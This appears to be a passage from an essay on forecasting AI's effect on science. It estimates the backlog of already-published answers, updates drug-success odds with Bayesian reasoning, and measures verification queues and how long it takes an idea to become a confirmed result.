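The share of results that were already in print shows how much of a burst comes from the backlog. About 30% of the results on the Erdős register that had seemed new were already in print. Two years of such counts give a fresh estimate of the backlog, by the same method as two searches of a sample. If models find 59 old answers in the first year and 36 in the second, the backlog was about 151 answers, and the rate k is ln(59/36), or about 0.5. Better models will find answers that earlier ones missed, which makes the backlog look larger and slower to shrink than it was. Rerunning an old model on the same list helps with this.

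To calculate a success rate, the forecaster needs to know how many problems were attempted. One way to know this is to give each new model the same fixed list of problems, with and without access to the literature. If scores rise equally in both conditions, the gain comes from better reasoning, and the forecaster should not change the forecast's inputs for reading.

In medicine, Phase 2 success rates are available years before approval rates. Some of LEAP's respondents noted that early AI-discovered drugs did unusually well in Phase 1 but were only average in Phase 2. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of ordinary drugs succeed in Phase 2, and that a forecaster gives a 20% chance that models that have read the literature have raised this to 45%. If 17 of the next 40 AI-chosen drugs succeed, which is 3.8 times as likely under the higher rate, the forecaster's 20% should rise to about 49%.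 This calculation holds only if the 40 include any drugs that companies quietly dropped.

The length of the queue for testing shows whether verification limits the pace. Dividing the queue by the number of results verified each year gives the expected wait. In the example, with a limit of 110, the wait is about eight months after the first year and 21 months after the fifth. Google and MIT researchers asked scientists this year whether their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and it would be easy to repeat that question yearly. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) estimates that the gap between scientific output and people's capacity to check it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. That range extrapolates the trend in how long a task an agent can complete, which doesn't measure how many results need checking, so a direct count of the queue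 is much more useful.

Measuring the time from idea to verified result requires the date somebody first recorded the idea and the date a proof checker, experiment or regulator confirmed it. If the typical gap shrinks, AI has sped up some of the slow steps, and the forecaster should raise p or V. When output is growing, averages over finished results understate the gap because many of the slower results are still unconfirmed. The forecaster should therefore take all the ideas recorded in one year, including untested ones, and calculate the share confirmed within two, five and ten years.
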